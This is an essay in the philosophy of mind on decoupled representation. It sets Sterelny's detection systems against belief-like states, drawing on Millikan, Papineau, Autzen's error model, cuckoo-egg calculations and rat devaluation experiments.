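# Decoupled representation as the step from detection systems to thought

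## What is a detection system, and what does it leave out?

In the philosophy of mind, a decoupled representation is an inner state that tracks something in the world but does not need one particular stimulus to evoke it, or does not lead to one fixed act. Several philosophers hold that thought begins with such states. They contrast these states with a simpler form of control, common among animals, in which one cue triggers one response. The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls this simpler form a "detection system" in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). It is hard to see what decoupling adds without knowing how much a detection system already does.

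A detection system produces a specific adaptive response to some feature of the environment by registering one specific signal. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, explains this definition with an example from Sterelny. A striking toad pushes air ahead of itself, as does a person swinging a magazine. Hair cells on a cockroach register the moving air, and their activity makes the cockroach run. The signal, moving air, is different from the feature that matters to the cockroach, which is the toad.

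Biologists have traced the middle of such a chain more closely in the cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus*, which bats hunt at night by echolocation. According to Artiga's *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, the cricket has eardrums on its forelegs and 60 to 70 auditory receptors behind them. About a quarter of these receptors fire mainly at high frequencies, including ultrasound, and excite a cell called Ascending Neuron 2. Firing in that cell is necessary and sufficient for the cricket to steer away. So there is an identifiable inner state between the cue and the act, and it has a single function.

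Real animals may never be this simple. Spurrett notes that some of Sterelny's own examples are more flexible than the definition allows, and treats the detection system as an idealisation that is useful even if no pure case exists. Sterelny also allows that an animal can acquire the link by simple associative learning, so it need not be inborn.

### Representation and error

The state between the gust and the run is a representation, in the sense needed here, if it stands in for something else in the control of what the system does and can be wrong about that thing. Smoke is a reliable sign of fire, but it doesn't represent fire in this sense because it cannot be wrong about it. Ganson's *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* makes the point in terms of probability. One thing carries information about another when it changes the other's probability, and information of that sort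 cannot be inaccurate.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains error in terms of biological function. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) defines the "proper function" of a type of thing as, roughly, what it has been doing that accounts for its continued reproduction. A particular instance can fail to perform that function, and failure may even be the usual outcome. The eyeblink reflex, for example, goes off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Similarly, the state that sets off the cockroach's run persists in the species because gusts came from predators often enough. When a door slams and the cockroach bolts, the same state occurs, but there is no predator. On Millikan's account that is misrepresentation, and it requires nothing more sophisticated than a hair cell and a reflex.

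Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, object to defining error by the history that gives an animal's internal state its function. They argue that this history lies outside the animal, so it can have no causal role inside it, and that only an outside observer could tell that the state was wrong. They want a system that can discover its own mistakes, as a person does who takes a rope for a snake and then looks again. That seems a good requirement for knowing that one is wrong, but it is less clear that a system must meet it to be wrong. The comparison between detection systems and thought requires only that a system can be wrong, whether or not it can discover the mistake.

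Millikan's paper also gives the best description of the kind of representation a detection system would contain. She starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. When the list and the contents of the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag if the list is a shopping list, which is directive, and in the list if it is an inventory, which is descriptive. Millikan proposes that some representations are both at once, and names them "pushmi-pullyu" representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her simplest case is a hen's food call. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it has a directive content, which she renders as "come here now and eat!". It can do this properly only if there is food where the hen calls, so it also has a descriptive content, "here's food now".

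On Millikan's reading, the call leads directly to the chick's action, without the chick forming a belief that there is food, consulting a desire to eat, and concluding that it should go over. She insists that such a state is more primitive than a pure description or a pure goal, because an animal can use a description only by combining it with a goal, and a goal only by combining it with facts. Combining them requires some capacity for practical inference, which a pushmi-pullyu state does not need. Detection systems fit this account well. In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, Papineau (2004) gives the example of a frog. The sensory states that make it turn its head and snap its tongue at a fly never lead to any other behaviour.

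Pushmi-pullyu states are not confined to detection systems, however. Millikan also counts human intentions among them, since an intention both directs what a person will do and describes a future she can plan around. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the notion, combined with the core of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by function, makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu one. If that is right, the label cannot distinguish simple states from sophisticated ones. Even so, a detection system has no separate belief and no separate desire.

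### Cheap, and easy to exploit

A detection system takes few resources to build and run because it needs only a sensor for one cue and a connection from that sensor to one routine. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect oleic acid, which forms as ant corpses decay. The ants do not need to recognise a corpse. Browne uses this case in *The Evolution of the Human Mind* to show how much adaptive behaviour an animal can get with minimal resources, as long as its surroundings are stable and the cue reliably accompanies what matters to the animal. A cue can even be wrong most of the time and still be useful, as in the eyeblink, where a false alarm does almost no harm and a miss can mean losing an eye.

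The same simplicity is also a weakness, because anything that can produce the cue can trigger the response. Spurrett repeats two of Sterelny's cases. Fireflies find mates by approaching the flash sequence typical of their species, and certain predators produce the same sequence and eat the fireflies that approach. Ants attack intruders that lack the right chemical signals, but parasitic beetles mimic those signals and the gestures that elicit food. Many plants use the length of the night as a cue to the season, and Ganson describes how floriculturists use artificial light to make plants flower out of season. The plants' light receptors are still working normally when this happens.

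Using several cues instead of one would make a firefly harder to deceive, and Sterelny's own theory builds on that. But better detection would not remove the firefly's other limits. Even if nobody could fool it, it would still respond to a flash in only one way, and only when there was a flash. It also could not rehearse its approach beforehand to see how it might end.

### Three things "decoupled" can mean

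Each of those limits has its own remedy, and philosophers have used the word "decoupled" for all of these remedies. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, warns that philosophers use more notions of decoupling than they realise, and lists six, three of which are relevant here.

A state is *response-independent* if it is not tied to any one behaviour. Papineau's example is an animal that sees a fruit tree. The animal shelters in the tree's shade when it wants to cool down and climbs the tree when it is hungry. If the same visual state guides both behaviours, that state is not tied to either.

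*Stimulus-independence* is freedom from what the agent senses now or has just sensed. *The minds of insects* (Webb, 2019) describes ants whose nest is a small hole in the ground, imperceptible from more than a few centimetres away. A foraging ant can't sense the nest for most of its trip, but it still keeps track of the nest's direction and distance, and updates this "home vector" as it moves.

*Offline use* means running a representation while it neither follows current input nor drives current action. For example, a person can imagine reaching for a cup while keeping her hand still. Millikan reports the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod's suggestion that the brain does this by inhibiting the normal connections to the motor pathways, so that the same machinery runs without moving anything.

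A representation can have some of these properties without the others. The animal under the fruit tree has response-independence, but it may need the tree in view, and what it sees guides what it does at that moment. The ant doesn't need its home in view, but its home vector lacks response-independence if we suppose that the ant uses it only to run home. Millikan supposes the same about bees. If a bee has a map in its head but uses the mark for nectar only to fly to the nectar, the mark is still a pushmi-pullyu state. The ant's vector is also not offline, because it changes with every leg of the journey and steers the run back.

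The imagined reach may be offline without being response-independent. On the view Millikan draws from Jeannerod's evidence, picturing a movement and intending it may be two sides of one representation, so that without the inhibition, imagining the reach would simply be reaching. Being offline is harder to separate from being stimulus-independent, since a process that does not follow current input is to that extent independent of it. Still, the sight of a cup on the table may start the process, and the imagined reach may be for that same cup. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors reserves "detached" for representations of things that are neither present nor triggered by some recent situation. By that standard, an imagined reach for a cup in front of you is offline but not detached.

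### Two claims about decoupling

People have also used the word to make two different claims. The first is that a state must be decoupled to represent anything. The second is that a state that is not decoupled may well represent something but is not part of thinking.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya use a row of dominoes to argue that a state can represent something only if it can occur in that thing's absence. The fall of the second tile indicates that the first has fallen, and it knocks over the third. But we learn nothing by saying that the second tile represents the first to the third, because the fall of the second already includes whatever effect the first had. Ganson discusses a similar example from the philosopher William Ramsey. A gun's firing pin moves when someone presses the trigger, so its movement carries information about the trigger, but that information plays no part in the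 pin's job. On this view, the same is true of a detector in an animal. Ward similarly concludes that a state that directs behaviour represents an outcome only if it could bring that outcome about through different behaviours, so a motor neuron that just makes a muscle contract does not represent one.

Ganson's reply concerns molluscs that snap their shells shut when it suddenly goes dark. If a population of them moved into waters without predators, every link from shadow to shell would work as before, but nearly every closure would be wasted effort. What a shadow indicates would have changed, so that information must have been part of the explanation of why the reflex used to succeed. This is not true of the firing pin. Artiga goes further and maintains that many detectors are full representations, not marginal ones.

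This is a good reply, though as Ganson acknowledges, it changes what needs explaining. The information explains why closing the shell succeeded, but an explanation of why the shell shut can still leave it out. The dispute may not get much further until the two sides agree on what talk of representation is supposed to explain.

The claim about thought does not depend on settling that. Sterelny calls decoupled representations "belief-like", and a belief can have many more causes and effects than a detector's response. In Artiga's example, a person may come to believe that it rained yesterday because she sees puddles or because someone told her, and the belief may lead her to take an umbrella, stay at home, or conclude that it has been a wet week. The activity of the cricket's neuron has no such range. Millikan accepts this contrast but rejects the claim about representation. She takes the hen's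 call and its inner counterparts to be genuine representations, but she expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later, because storing information with no immediate use is a more advanced ability. Even if Ganson is right that the mollusc has a representation, it does not follow that the mollusc thinks.

The arguments for the two claims also tend to rely on different senses of "decoupled". The domino argument is about independence from the stimulus. On Sterelny's definition, as Spurrett quotes it, a decoupled representation tracks some aspect of the world but does not have the function of controlling a particular behaviour. So if a critic shows that an animal registers fruit trees only when it is looking at one, that is a problem for the first requirement but may not be one for Sterelny's.

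Neither claim covers trying out actions before taking them. Daniel Dennett uses the term "Popperian creature" for an agent that tests actions on an inner model before risking them in the world. An emulator, which predicts what an action would do to the body or the environment, is one candidate for such a model. Offline use is necessary for this kind of testing but not sufficient, because an agent hasn't tested a reach if imagining it makes no difference to what the agent does later.

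## How does Sterelny get from detection systems to belief-like states?

A detection system works well as long as its one cue accompanies what matters to the animal. Sterelny's account of how belief-like states evolved begins with cases where the cue doesn't. He builds on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose environmental complexity thesis holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with complexity in its environment. Complexity here is relative to the animal because, as Spurrett explains in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, only variation that affects what the organism should do counts. Candles, for example, introduced such variation for moths, for which always flying towards light had been a good enough rule.

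Sterelny predicts that selection will favour better control if its benefits to the animal outweigh its disadvantages and if some available variation would provide it. These conditions matter because sensors and brains use energy, and selection can only modify what a lineage already has. The thesis therefore does not predict that animals in complicated surroundings will become clever. Browne points out that almost all the species that have ever existed were well adapted without being highly intelligent.

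### Transparent, translucent and hostile environments

An environment is informationally transparent to an animal when the cues it can sense correspond simply and reliably to the things that matter to it. In such an environment, a detection system is hard to improve on. In a translucent environment, the correspondence is messy because things that matter in the same way look different, or things that matter in different ways look alike. This can happen without deception, as when poor light makes ripe and unripe fruit look the same.

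In a hostile environment, other organisms make cues unreliable because they gain from it. The central idea of Sterelny's *Thought in a hostile world* (2003) is that thought is a response to threat, and that enemies do harm by hiding and misleading as well as by attacking. Browne compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Every animal would benefit if all signals were honest, but each does better still if the others are honest and it is not. Deception cannot become universal, however, because it depends on honest signals. An edible moth that copies a toxic moth's colours is protected only because those colours do signal poison in the toxic moth.

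Hostility is also worse than ordinary noise, such as poor light, because the other side adapts when an animal gets better at detection. If birds reject eggs of the wrong colour, cuckoos whose eggs are the right colour leave more young, and colour becomes a worse guide to which eggs are the birds' own.

### Robust tracking and the cuckoo's egg

Sterelny's first improvement on the detection system is robust tracking, which changes the input side. The animal registers one feature of the world through several cues, so a single misleading cue does not determine its response. His example is the reed warbler, in whose nest cuckoos lay eggs that can closely resemble its own. Whether the warbler rejects an egg depends on the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest recently. The timing matters because a warbler that has not yet laid any eggs that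 season has good reason to reject one it finds in its nest, as Spurrett (2018) notes in *The Descent of Preferences*.

Some invented numbers show how much a second cue can add. Suppose that 5% of the eggs in warblers' nests are cuckoo eggs, and that one cue, say an odd colour, appears on 90% of cuckoo eggs and 10% of warbler eggs. In a thousand eggs, the cue picks out 45 of the 50 cuckoo eggs and 95 of the 950 warbler eggs. An egg with the cue therefore has a 32% chance (45 in 140) of being a cuckoo's. A warbler that threw out every such egg would lose about two of its own for each cuckoo egg it removed.

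Suppose a second cue has the same rates and is conditionally independent of the first, meaning that among cuckoo eggs, and among the warbler's own, whether one cue fires makes no difference to how likely the other is to fire. On average, both cues will fire for 40.5 of the cuckoo eggs and 9.5 of the warbler's own. An egg that sets off both therefore has a 40.5 in 50 chance of being a cuckoo's, or 81%.

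The warbler may not need the second cue, because a 32% chance may be enough to act on if keeping a cuckoo's egg is much worse than losing one of its own. If losing one of its own eggs counts as a loss of 1 and keeping a cuckoo's egg counts as a loss of *c*, rejecting eggs on one cue is better than keeping them when 45*c* is greater than 95, or *c* is above about 2.1. The table compares the total loss per thousand eggs under four rules, for two values of *c*.

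| Rule | Cuckoo eggs kept | Own eggs rejected | Loss if *c* = 4 | Loss if *c* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every egg | 50 | 0 | 200 | 950 |
| Reject if the colour cue fires | 5 | 95 | 115 | 190 |
| Reject only if both cues fire | 9.5 | 9.5 | 47.5 | 190 |
| Reject if either cue fires | 0.5 | 180.5 | 182.5 | 190 |

When *c* is 4, requiring both cues cuts the loss from 115 to 47.5, so the second cue is worth having if getting it adds less than 67.5 to the loss. When *c* is 19, the second cue is worth nothing. An egg that sets off only one cue has a 5% chance of being a cuckoo's, the same as an unexamined egg. Keeping such an egg and rejecting it are then equally bad on average, so colour alone does as well as any rule that uses both cues. A warbler that used resources on better eyesight or memory to get the second cue would be worse off.

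The rise from 32% to 81% also depends on the cues being independent. If the same eggs always set off both the colour cue and a size cue, checking the size would add nothing. This is a reason to combine different kinds of evidence, as the warbler does when it uses both the egg's appearance and a cuckoo's recent visit.

Using several cues also helps when cuckoos get better at mimicry. Suppose the colour cue came to fire for only half of cuckoo eggs. Colour alone would then give a 21% chance of a cuckoo, but colour together with a second cue that still worked as before would give 70%. To get this protection, the animal has to build and run more sensors, combine what they register and, if one of the cues is a cuckoo sighting, remember what it saw.

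According to Metapsychology's review of his collection *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, Sterelny treated robust tracking in some earlier essays as the point at which detection becomes representation. In the 2003 book, he requires more than robust tracking before he calls a state belief-like. The warbler may track cuckoo eggs well, but the tracking described so far only determines whether it rejects an egg.

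### From several cues to several responses

The second improvement, response breadth, is on the output side. An animal has it when registering one state of affairs can lead to different behaviours. In one of Sterelny's examples, an animal that has noticed a predator may flee at once, approach it, or carry on but watch more closely, perhaps depending on its own condition. Papineau repeats another of Sterelny's examples, in which a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, prepare to fight, or merely become more alert.

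Response breadth is useful when the best action varies from one occasion to the next. A monkey that hid from every eagle, however far away, would go hungry. But choosing among responses takes more time and information than a reflex does. Recognising an eagle does not determine the response, so the monkey must also take account of such things as distance and cover.

On Spurrett's reconstruction, robust tracking and response breadth together give decoupled representation. The animal's actions can then depend on patterns in information gathered over time, and on its own state as well as the world's. Sterelny uses Godfrey-Smith's phrase "fuel for success" for true beliefs, because stored information about the world helps an animal in many different actions without being tied to any of them.

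Sterelny sometimes defines decoupling in terms of output alone, however, rather than as a combination. In a passage quoted in a blog post, *Decoupled Representation* (2005), he calls it "nothing but very broad-banded response". According to the post, he accepts that a single cue could in principle produce a decoupled representation, but thinks this is unlikely to evolve, because single cues are relatively unreliable and a belief-like state has to be reliable. So the connection between decoupling and robust tracking depends on a claim about how errors affect selection.

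### Autzen on errors and reliability

Sterelny conjectures that decoupling a state changes how selection acts on errors. If a tracking state drives just one type of behaviour, selection can favour a mechanism that makes more errors, as long as those errors do little harm. A cockroach, for example, loses little by running from a slammed door. But once a state is no longer tied to one behaviour, Sterelny thinks there is no longer any reason to accept more misses in order to avoid false alarms, or the reverse, so selection should favour the more reliable mechanism.

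Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, tests both parts of this conjecture with a simple model. An animal either faces a predator or does not, registers one or the other, and flees or keeps feeding accordingly. A correct response has a payoff of 1, a needless flight 0.5 and a missed predator 0.1. A calm mechanism gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no predator, and misses 10% of predators. A jumpy mechanism gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no predator, and misses 5% of predators.

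If predators are present half the time, the jumpy mechanism does better, with an expected payoff of 0.953 against 0.943. Sterelny would expect this, because the jumpy mechanism makes more false alarms, which do less harm than misses. If predators are present only 1% of the time, the calm mechanism does better, by 0.974 to 0.950, even though a miss still does more harm than a false alarm. With these payoffs, the jumpy mechanism does better only if predators are present more than about 36% of the time.

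Autzen concludes that Sterelny's claim, as a general claim, commits the base-rate fallacy. Sterelny compares how harmful the two errors are but ignores how often each one is possible. The claim would be correct if a predator were as likely to be present as absent.

Autzen's charge depends on reading Sterelny strictly, as claiming that selection can favour the jumpy mechanism if and only if false alarms do less harm than misses. But Sterelny wrote that selection *can* favour the mechanism with more errors, and the case with common predators shows that it can. The correction still matters to anyone who applies the idea. The threshold of 2.1 in the egg case, for example, assumes that 5% of eggs are a cuckoo's. If only 1% were, an egg that set off the colour cue would have only an 8% chance of being a cuckoo's, and *c* would have to exceed 11 for rejecting it to be the better choice.

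Sterelny's conjecture fares better when states and behaviour are not tightly linked. In this version of the model, the animal has more behaviours to choose from, and its choice depends on background information as well as on whether it has registered a predator. Registering one makes avoidance likely but not certain. Autzen counts one mechanism as more reliable than another if it has a lower rate of one type of error and no higher rate of the other. By that standard, neither the calm mechanism nor the jumpy one is more reliable. But if two mechanisms differ only in how many predators they miss, the one that misses fewer has the higher expected payoff, as Sterelny's conjecture implies.

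The model vindicates Sterelny only partly. If what the animal registered made no difference to what it did, accuracy would bring no benefit. And if we ranked mechanisms by their misses first, however many false alarms they gave, selection could favour the one we had ranked as less reliable. More awkwardly for Sterelny, selection in the model also favours reliability when detection is tightly linked to response, and favours it more strongly there, other things being equal, so decoupling does not introduce the pressure towards accuracy.

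The model may not capture Sterelny's own reason for the conjecture, however. It keeps the assumption that failing to avoid a predator is always worse than avoiding one that isn't there. Sterelny thought that when a state has many uses, neither kind of error is always worse. Suppose that a warbler used its memory of nearby cuckoos to decide both whether to reject an egg and whether to leave the nest to feed. A false alarm might lose it an egg in the first case and a meal in the second, so a bias that suited one decision could be wrong for the other. The warbler would then do better to have an accurate memory and apply a different degree of caution to each decision. That reasoning seems right, but testing it would take a model with several decisions whose errors do different amounts of harm.

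### Why Sterelny treats desires differently

Unlike the state inside a detection system, a belief-like state is not tied to a particular response, so an animal with several possible responses needs some way to choose among them. Sterelny rejects the natural assumption that desires evolved for this purpose and for the same reasons as beliefs.

Sterelny compares preferences with drives. A preference, in his sense, is motivation based on a representation of some state of the external world, and it lets an animal reason about how to bring that state about. A drive such as thirst signals that the body has departed from the condition it needs to maintain. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks instead of simply acting on thirst.

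Sterelny's answer relies on a difference between the outside world and the body. Predators and parasites gain by deceiving an animal, but the parts of its body share its evolutionary interests and gain nothing by deceiving one another. Selection should therefore tend to make the inner environment transparent, meaning that the body's signals of its needs are clear and easy to read. Simple control systems work well in transparent environments. If two drives conflict, for example, a built-in ranking can determine which one the animal acts on. Sterelny cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in the early 1990s that layers of simple control systems could produce intelligent behaviour with very little representation.

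Sterelny allows that hominids, and perhaps a few other animals, have some preferences. The advantages he lists include freedom from immediate reward, the ability to learn new wants, and easier choice when there are many possible actions. But he thinks that even in humans the change is incomplete. He doubts that the preferences we attribute to people even roughly match the inner states that control what they do.

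Spurrett accepts most of Sterelny's account of belief but rejects this contrast. He argues that a body can be translucent even if no part of it is hostile. For example, artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugars, and the response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body. To sense temperature, the body must combine signals from several kinds of receptor, which are spread unevenly over the skin. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett adds that the body also contains some hostility, since genes within one individual can have conflicting interests, and most large organisms are home to others whose interests may differ from theirs.

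Even perfect inner signals would not solve the problem. A cold animal may know exactly how cold it is and still have to choose between shivering, huddling with others and moving somewhere warmer. These options differ in how much energy and time they take and how dangerous they are, and the differences change with the circumstances. A fixed ranking of drives will often be good enough, but Spurrett points out that it has the same weaknesses as a detection system, including being open to exploitation.

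This is the more damaging objection. Sterelny could accept that an animal needs robust tracking of its bodily needs, and reply that this gives it better drives without any representation of a goal. But if knowing its needs accurately is not enough for an animal to know what to do, the reliability of its inner signals cannot show that it has no use for preferences.

Spurrett also thinks that Sterelny is trying to explain the wrong thing. In his view, the core of desire is how strongly an agent is moved towards one option or another, and a preference represents the reward to expect from an action or a state. He treats reasoning about means and ends as a further ability to simulate how one state of the world would lead to another and to evaluate the results with the same sensitivity to reward that guides ordinary behaviour. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Sterelny's claim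 that few animals reason about represented goals could be true even if many have preferences in Spurrett's sense, and Spurrett also expects such reasoning to be rare.

In his later paper on the priority of preferences, Spurrett argues that preferences could even have evolved before decoupled representations. Part of his evidence comes from model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, compares the reward it gets with the reward it expected, and adjusts how it ranks actions in each situation. The program can learn to choose well without any model of how one situation leads to another. Such programs often start with a description of their situation that an animal would have to work out for itself, so Spurrett adds evidence from bodies and brains. A dog cannot walk and scratch with the same leg at once, so its nervous system must settle competing demands on its limbs.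 Neuroscientists studying eye movements found that activity in the neural maps that help select where to look tracked the learned value of each target. Spurrett claims only that this order of evolution was possible. If preferences did evolve first, animals could already choose between actions when decoupled representations appeared, and those representations let the choice depend on things the animal was not currently sensing.

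Papineau doubts that there is a sharp line between drives and preferences. Sterelny counts the ability to learn new wants as one advantage of preferences, but many birds and mammals have this ability. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark, and will learn other behaviours just to pass it. Papineau argues that humans want a wider range of things because they can represent a wider range of things.

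### How late did decoupled representation appear?

According to Papineau, Sterelny conjectures that decoupled representation may not have emerged until great apes began to track one another's mental states. Sterelny considers animals' knowledge of space and of causes as possible earlier cases, but finds no clear evidence that either guides a broad range of behaviour. His conjecture is hard to reconcile with his own example of the vervet monkey, which is not an ape and has several responses to an eagle.

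Sterelny's treatment of rats shows how demanding his standard for decoupling is. In experiments by the psychologist Tony Dickinson, rats learned to press a lever for food, but stopped if food came just as often when they didn't press. If a brief flash preceded the food that came without pressing, they did learn to press, as though they judged that both the flash and the lever could bring food. Sterelny accepts that this is a sophisticated sensitivity to causes, but he denies that it is decoupled, because the experiments show the rats using the information only to press levers.

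Papineau agrees about this case and suggests why the rat is limited. Its knowledge that pressing brings food may just be its disposition to press when hungry. If so, that knowledge could not guide anything else. But he expects decoupled representation to be much more widespread than Sterelny does, because he would define it by whether an animal with different motives can use the same representation in different ways. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, goes further and argues that, properly understood, it is ubiquitous among multicellular animals. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against Christensen, but concedes that Sterelny's account gives few details of how simple control gradually becomes complex control. Without those details, where decoupling begins depends heavily on what counts as a second response.

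## When is a representation free of any one response?

Sterelny's vervet monkey has several responses to a martial eagle, but this may not be a case of response breadth, because the monkey may register more than the presence of an eagle. Suppose it has one inner state for an eagle close by, another for an eagle at a middle distance and a third for an eagle far away, and each state triggers one act. Then the monkey has three detection systems, and none of these states is free of its response. According to Papineau, Sterelny mentions this objection in a footnote and credits it to Matteo Mameli and Peter Godfrey-Smith.

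The objection applies well beyond monkeys. If an animal acts differently on two occasions, something must have differed between them. If the animal could sense that difference, a critic can add it to the account of what the animal perceived and describe the two acts as responses to two different perceptions.

Sterelny replies that the representation of a martial eagle as such is still decoupled, even if the representation of an eagle at a given distance is not. Papineau accepts this. But the reply works only if the monkey has a state that occurs whenever it sees an eagle, at any distance, and that contributes to all three acts. If the monkey just has three detectors that respond to eagles, "martial eagle" is our name for what triggers them, and nothing in the monkey corresponds to it. An experiment could help settle this. If the monkey learned at a distance that a particular eagle was harmless,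 and then ignored it at close range too, its three responses would probably depend on a shared state.

Frogs seem to lack a representation that is free of any one response. They use vision to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from looming threats, and Papineau cites evidence that lesions in a frog's visual system can impair one of these abilities without impairing the others. A frog therefore responds to what it sees in several ways, but each response depends on different visual information.

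Counting responses may be a poor way to measure decoupling. *Decoupled Representation* points out that an animal could choose among many acts by relying on immediate cues, each specific to one function, and so have response breadth without decoupling. An animal could also use long-term memory and a decoupled representation to make a single yes-or-no decision. The post concludes that response breadth and decoupling probably tend to occur together because decoupled representations help an animal choose well among many options, which is an empirical claim rather than a matter of definition.

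### The same perception under different motives

Papineau proposes that a representation is decoupled when it leads to different acts when combined with different motives. He defines a motivational state as one whose function is to produce some definite effect, such as getting food or warmth. The function of a belief-like state is to provide information about the circumstances, and so about which act will satisfy whichever motive is active, rather than to produce a definite effect of its own.

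An animal that sees a fruit tree ten metres away with no predator near it may climb the tree when it is hungry and shelter under it when it is hot. The same perception can lead to either response, however much detail we include in it, which avoids the finer-perception objection. Papineau calls this kind of decoupling "absolute" because it remains when we add further belief-like states to the description.

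An observer could still mistake two representations in a particular animal for one. As Papineau notes, the animal might respond to the tree's shadow when it is hot and to the fruit when it is hungry, in which case it has two representations with one use each. A good test therefore needs a stimulus without separate parts that suit separate motives, so the sound of a bell is a better choice than a tree.

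### Do rats know what pressing a lever is for?

Papineau's criterion depends on what an animal learns when a reward follows something it does. In stimulus-response (S-R) learning, the reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, but the animal does not register what the response is good for. In response-outcome (R-O) learning, it also registers which outcome the response produces. Suppose a hungry rat has often got food by pressing a lever when a bell rings. After S-R learning, it will press whenever it hears the bell, even if it is not hungry, whereas after R-O learning it will press only when it is hungry. Papineau concludes that only R-O learning implies decoupling in his sense. S-R learning could still produce response breadth, because an animal could learn one response to a distant tree and another to a nearby one.

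Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether rats learn about the outcome. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type that did not depend on pressing. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had earned by pressing, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they gave the rats an extinction test, in which the rats could press the lever again but got no food for it.

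No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. An S-R link should have been equally strong in both groups, yet the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. A general effect of the aversion treatment cannot explain this, because both groups had acquired aversions, which later tests confirmed were comparably strong. Adams and Dickinson got the same result whether the rats encountered the two foods on separate days or in strict alternation within each session. In training, the rats must have learned something that connected pressing with one particular food.

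Rats do not always show this sensitivity. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing for a food they had come to dislike. Pressing also tends to be more sensitive to devaluation when the number of rewards depends on the number of presses than when a reward becomes available only after some time has passed. So it may be a mistake to ask whether rats have decoupled representations in general, because the same rat might press a lever to get the food in its first week and out of habit in its fourth.

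Devaluation changes what a food is worth to the rat, whereas Papineau's criterion concerns changes of motive, as when a hungry rat becomes full. The evidence on changes of motive is messier. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier work in which a change of motive affected lever pressing only after the rats had consumed the reward in their new state. Similarly, when the experimenters paired sucrose with illness just once, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. Balleine and Dickinson call this "incentive learning", because the rat has to discover by direct experience that the value of the reward has changed. In the 1981 experiments, the experimenters paired the food with illness several times, which gave the rats a chance to discover this.

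The psychologist Robert Rescorla got a different result. His rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another. After he paired one reward with illness a single time, the rats less often performed the act that had earned it, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close each act was to the reward. In their earlier experiments, the rats had to press the lever and then push a panel to reach the food, but Rescorla's apparatus did not require the second step.

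To test this, they trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two acts in order. Half learned to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half learned the reverse. The reward was water at first and then, for one session, sucrose. Eight rats were injected with lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately after the sucrose session. The other eight were injected six hours later, too late to reduce the value of the sucrose. In an extinction test the next day, the two groups performed the first act about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second act significantly less. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately after training, and half of them then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced how often they performed the first act but had no effect on the second.

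Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two acts. The first depends on the reward's value as the rat has experienced it. A Pavlovian process influences the second. This process is based on the association of cues with the reward rather than on knowledge of what the act achieves.

A simple version of Papineau's test could therefore produce both false negatives and false positives. A rat that has learned that pressing brings food may still press when it is full, because it has not yet discovered that food is worth less to it then. A change of motive may also immediately affect an act performed right next to the food, even though knowledge of the act's outcome plays no part. It would be safer to test an act performed some distance from the reward, and to let the rat sample each reward under each motive beforehand.

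### A bell, two motives and two acts

Papineau imagines a rat that responds to a bell by pressing a lever if it is hungry and pulling a chain if it is thirsty. Suppose that, while the bell rings, the lever delivers food and the chain delivers water, and the rat has practised both acts. By Papineau's criterion, its representation of the bell is decoupled because the rat's response to the sound depends on its motive.

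However, a table that links the bell and hunger to pressing, and the bell and thirst to pulling, would produce the same behaviour. Papineau holds that S-R learning cannot make behaviour sensitive to motives in this way, but that is true only if the stimuli exclude signals from the animal's own body. If hunger and thirst can serve as cues, the rat may have one state for "bell while hungry" and another for "bell while thirsty", each tied to its own response. The finer-perception objection then applies again, with the extra detail coming from inside the body.

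A rat that keeps fact and motive apart instead stores what the lever delivers and what the chain delivers, and its current motive determines which it tries to get. We cannot learn which mechanism a rat has by testing it on what it has practised. We need to teach it a new fact under one motive and then see whether it uses that fact under the other.

While the rat is hungry, the experimenter swaps the supplies, so the lever now delivers water and the chain delivers food. The rat presses the lever, gets water it does not want, and eventually changes to the chain. Later, the experimenter makes the rat thirsty, disconnects both devices so that the rat cannot learn anything new during the test, and rings the bell.

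| Situation when the bell rings | Rat with one entry per pairing | Rat that keeps fact and motive apart |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry, before the swap | Presses lever | Presses lever |
| Thirsty, before the swap | Pulls chain | Pulls chain |
| Hungry, after learning about the swap | Pulls chain | Pulls chain |
| Thirsty, with no further training | Pulls chain | Presses lever |

The two rats differ only in the last row. The rat with the table of pairings has not been thirsty since the swap, so its entry for thirst has not changed. The other rat learned while hungry that the lever delivers water. It can use that knowledge when thirsty, even though pressing the lever has never relieved its thirst. Incentive learning should not be an obstacle, because this rat drank the same water when thirsty during its original training.

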